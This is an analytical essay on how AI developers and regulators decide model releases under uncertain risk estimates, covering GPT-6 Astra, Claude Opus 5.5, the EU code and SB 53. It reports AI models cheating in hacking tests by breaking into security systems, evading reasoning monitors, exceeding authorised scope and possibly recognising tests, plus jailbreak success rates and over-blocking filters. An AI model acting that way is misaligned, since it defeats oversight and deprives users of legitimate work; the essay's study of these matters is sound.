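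Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer, which could use its lead to take extra precautions without a new regulator. The pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. He thinks it is unclear who is ahead and that current leads are a few months at most, so such a pause would be short. Government bans and international agreements could last longer, but he warns that they might become permanent, or drive the work into secret projects or to less careful states.

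Competition also weakens the influence of everyone except the least cautious developer. If ten developers have equally capable AI models, and each has a 10% chance of being relaxed enough about risk to release its model fully, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. If one does, the public faces the full danger, whatever the median citizen or the other nine developers would have preferred. A limit that binds all ten would let the decision reflect a more representative attitude to risk, but only if the developers outside it are too far behind to matter.

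## How developers and regulators decide in practice

Developers of advanced AI models rarely explain a release by comparing the net values of several options. They usually set limits in advance, test whether the model has crossed any of them, and decide which safeguards it needs. Neither OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 includes an average net value or a spread penalty. Outsiders can still compare these decisions with the formal rules by looking at what each company was uncertain about, how it acted on that uncertainty, and whether it counted the benefits.

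### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as finding new security holes without human help, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a developer might be barred from releasing a model that raises the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated amount.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should play a more direct part in decisions if the estimates become more reliable.

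In the invented example, suppose a regulator allows a release to carry at most a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The average estimate is 1.4% for full release and 0.14% for staged release, so the developer could adopt a simple capability threshold, under which any AI model as capable as this one needs the restrictions of staged release. Testers would then only have to measure capability. But under the estimate of 4% for full release, staged release carries a 0.4% chance, twice the limit. Someone who saw only the threshold could not tell that the analysts disagreed about whether the restrictions were enough.

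Tests can also leave it unclear whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. Let *q* be the probability that it has, *C* the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *H* the expected harm from leaving out necessary ones. On average, it is better to

*treat the threshold as crossed if q > C / (C + H)*

If *C* is 1 unit and *H* is 49, the developer should treat its AI model as having crossed the threshold even when the probability is only 2%. A company that assumes the worst until it has better evidence may therefore be following the expected-value rule, so its caution doesn't show that it penalizes disagreement between risk estimates.

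### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had only preliminary test results and expert assessments of Astra in early August. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level either by finding and exploiting new security holes unaided or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it began preparing safeguards for it and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

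OpenAI's approach resembles the worst-case rule, though the company applied it to only one question and only until it had more evidence. The expected-value rule could have led to the same decision, since a few weeks of delay did little harm compared with what a Critical AI model could do without suitable safeguards.

More tests then resolved most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. OpenAI reported in September that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

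The remaining doubt was about the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make an AI model break its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including programs that screen conversations for misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a stricter test, which a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

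OpenAI also worried that Astra might attack systems without being asked. It gave models hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Even 100 independent tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

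OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. This made the tests less reassuring, because OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that these results came largely from tests with such instructions and that Astra generally respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

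OpenAI assumed that Astra's abilities were dangerous when it was unsure about them, but it judged the safeguards sufficient despite its doubts and limited access to the most dangerous capabilities. Its September announcement says that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", without saying how much risk would be too much. The same evidence could therefore have justified a stricter decision, and outsiders have no figure they can use to dispute OpenAI's decision.

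OpenAI did consider benefits, mostly when deciding how to release Astra. It wanted defenders to have the model's hacking abilities, and it accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the interruptions could affect tasks unrelated to security and would stop tasks running through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI said it expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. The company was therefore giving up some value for extra safety, as a developer does when it chooses a staged release over a full one, but it published no estimate of the value lost or the safety gained.

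Giving a limited set of organisations access to Astra first probably added little safety. Paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and a few days are too short to learn much about rare or well-hidden misuse. The lasting restriction on advanced hacking probably reduced the danger far more.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The two decisions look like a pass-or-fail rule, in which failures that testers observe can stop a release but the possibility of failures they have missed does not. However, two cases are weak evidence for any rule, and OpenAI may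 also have had unpublished commercial reasons.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) applies two thresholds for help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5.

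Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 rested mainly on a comparison with an earlier AI model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed similarly and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2, which limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. This is reasonable evidence on the question Anthropic asked, which was whether Opus 5.5 was good enough to reach the higher level. When OpenAI assessed Astra in August, it asked whether it could rule that level out. A model that is probably below a threshold can therefore pass Anthropic's test and fail OpenAI's.

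The result also depends on how Anthropic defines its thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, objects that Anthropic had recently raised the CB-2 threshold, which used to cover significant help to people trying to make new weapons but now covers only AI models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the changes to its policy, along with a new threshold for automating AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more about a danger. But if it does so just as its AI models are getting close to the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger is still some way off or only the definition has changed. Anthropic could address this by publishing results under both definitions for a year or so.

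#### A worse rating for the same argument

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, to "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of Fable 5, its most capable generally available AI model, as "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its AI models in hacking tests. According to a news summary carried by Webull, Anthropic's existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the more conservative rating.

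This decision comes closest to a spread penalty, because the rating became worse when Anthropic's confidence fell, even though its main argument still stood. Anthropic used no formula to show how much the uncertainty counted, and the incidents may also have made the danger itself seem somewhat greater.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the new rating did not prevent the release of Opus 5.5 or broadly slow the company's development. A weak spread penalty, such as *k* = 0.05 in the invented example, likewise lowers the score of full release without changing the choice. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's caution about uncertainty affects its decisions without knowing what rating would have stopped the release.

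#### Benefits and blocked requests

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, and that one tester used it to finish a software migration in under a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic does not weigh such benefits against the dangers when deciding whether the model has reached a threshold.

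The benefits matter more when Anthropic decides which requests to block. In August it cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because they had stopped too much legitimate work, but it still blocked requests in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It did the reverse for hacking requests to Opus 5.5, temporarily adopting a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on making its filters block fewer harmless requests.

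The formula for uncertain thresholds also applies to single requests. Suppose that blocking a legitimate request does 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful one does 999. To minimize expected harm, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If analysts disagree about how much harm a harmful answer does, the expected-value rule uses only their average estimate, whereas a rule that also penalizes disagreement would set a lower cutoff and block more requests. Anthropic's wider margin could reflect such a penalty. It could also reflect only a higher average estimate of harm, since Anthropic gave Opus 5.5's capabilities as the reason.

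### Whether the frameworks sound too confident

Critics of these documents complain that words like "low" and "not reached" suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A prominent example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its AI models automating research. Even with access to some unpublished material, METR did not think the report adequately supported the claim. METR was criticising the argument, and could still believe that the risk was very low.

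*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about an alignment rating. Its author doubts that some of the tests measure what they are meant to, and points out that an AI model may realise it is being tested. The AI models that judge the results are also very similar to the ones they judge. The author accepts that these problems do not make Opus 4.8 unsafe, but they do weaken the evidence for the rating.

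Opus 4.8 also did not get its own Risk Report, because Anthropic judged it no more capable than Mythos Preview, which the company had already assessed. Comparisons like this save a lot of work and are often sensible, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos Preview, such as underestimating its risks, carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it.

Verbal ratings can hide large disagreements. Anthropic's August report argues its case on misalignment through a series of claims, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as the most formal of the report's three analyses. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader could plausibly take these to mean 1% and 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe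 by this route. Another could plausibly take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%, fifteen times as much.

The ratings also depend on safeguards working as described. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that its filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web highlighted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better tests of the AI model's abilities would not have revealed this.

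Defenders of verbal ratings can reply that numbers would be worse. Analysts disagree so much about the number of attackers and the damage that a published estimate of 1.4% would look far more precise than it is, and a company that released an AI model because its estimate was 1.4% instead of 1.6% would be wrong to treat that difference as meaningful. Koessler and her co-authors gave much the same reason for relying on capability thresholds.

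The reply is a convincing argument against letting one number decide a release automatically, but a weaker one for leaving numbers out, because uncertainty expressed in words is just as large and harder to see. Publishing a range with the assumptions behind it would let outsiders say which assumption they reject. Detailed reports already help with this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the August report with revealing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

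### Making exceptions for competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its main safety policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

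Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy, also from February, links its analysis of weapons risks to recommendations for the whole industry. It includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Anthropic therefore does consider benefits, but as a general argument for staying at the front of the field, which could support almost any release that helps it stay there.

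Under an exception for competitors, the limit applies to a release's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what would have happened anyway, instead of its absolute risk, the total danger. Full release carries an average chance of catastrophe of 1.4%, far above the earlier limit of 0.2%. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous AI model in its place when the developer holds back, the developer's release adds only 0.14 percentage points, so it passes.

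Every other developer can make the same calculation. If ten companies each expect one of the others to release, all ten can pass a limit on marginal risk, and the public faces a danger seven times the limit. Each company may be right about what its rivals will do, because they are all reasoning the same way. Marginal risk correctly measures one company's own effect, so Anthropic's position is defensible, but a regulator whose rules bind all ten companies should use absolute risk.

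The EU's code of practice includes a narrow exception of the same kind. Developers who sign it do not have to meet its requirements for protecting an AI model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, and the exception depends on a model that is already public rather than on a guess about what a rival will do next.

### What regulators require

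The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of capability, and explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

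The code also requires a safety margin. It must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the AI model's capabilities improve
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the AI model could do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off

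Nearly all of these examples are ways the danger could be worse than expected. The margin is therefore closer to a one-sided penalty than to the standard deviation, since an unusually optimistic estimate gives no reason to widen it. It also covers cases that a spread penalty misses. If four analysts give the same estimate but similar assessments have usually been too low, the spread is zero, but the developer still needs a margin.

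However, the code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk. Two developers with the same evidence could choose margins that differ tenfold and both argue that they had complied. They would at least have to tell the EU's AI Office what their margins are and under what foreseeable conditions their case for release would no longer hold. Analysts who use robust decision-making similarly look for the conditions under which a plan fails.

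California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to the developer. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, apply safeguards and review those safeguards before a release. When a developer releases a new advanced AI model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

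SB 53 defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It does not specify how likely such an incident can be before a developer must hold back a release, how to combine rival estimates, or whether to add a margin. A developer could comply by following the expected-value rule, penalising spread or planning for the worst case, as long as it described its approach honestly and kept to it. The law makes decisions easier to check, but it does little to make them more cautious if a developer's published framework is permissive.

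### When a limit ignores benefits

The EU code's test for whether a risk is acceptable does not mention benefits. Leaving out benefits distinguishes a threshold with a margin from a one-sided penalty, even when both subtract the same amount for uncertainty.

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.2% and requires a margin of one semideviation, counting only estimates above the average. For full release the average chance of catastrophe is 1.4% and the semideviation is 1.3 percentage points, so the developer must compare 2.7% with the limit. Add one more option, a minor release to some hobbyists, which carries 5% of the danger of full release and brings only 0.04 units of benefit:

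| | Full release | Staged release | Minor release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Average chance of catastrophe | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| Chance including the margin | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.135% |
| **Within the 0.2% limit?** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
| Net value across the four estimates | −20 to 19 | 2 to 5.9 | −1.96 to −0.01 |
| **Average minus one semideviation** | **−7** | **3.30** | **−1.31** |

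The limit rules out staged release, even though staged release is better than holding back under all four estimates. Any rule that compares net values and favors an option that is better under every estimate would accept it over holding back. Staged release would have passed without the margin, so the extra caution here means losing between 2 and 5.9 units of value, depending on which estimate is right.

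The minor release passes, although it is worse than holding back under all four estimates. A developer could still profit from such a release. If the developer gets half of the benefit and bears 1% of the harm, as in the earlier example, it gains 0.013 units on average while everyone else loses 0.67.

A regulator could avoid both results by making the limit depend partly on benefits. For example, it could reject any release whose expected harm exceeds its benefit under every estimate, which would rule out the minor release. It could also raise the limit from 0.2% to 0.5% for any release whose benefit exceeds its expected harm under every estimate, which would allow staged release but not full release.

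However, there is a good argument for keeping the limit fixed. The developer usually supplies the estimates of benefit, and it would have a strong reason to exaggerate them if a larger benefit allowed it to take more risk. The ceiling of 0.5% limits the effect of such exaggeration because it applies however large the claimed benefit is.
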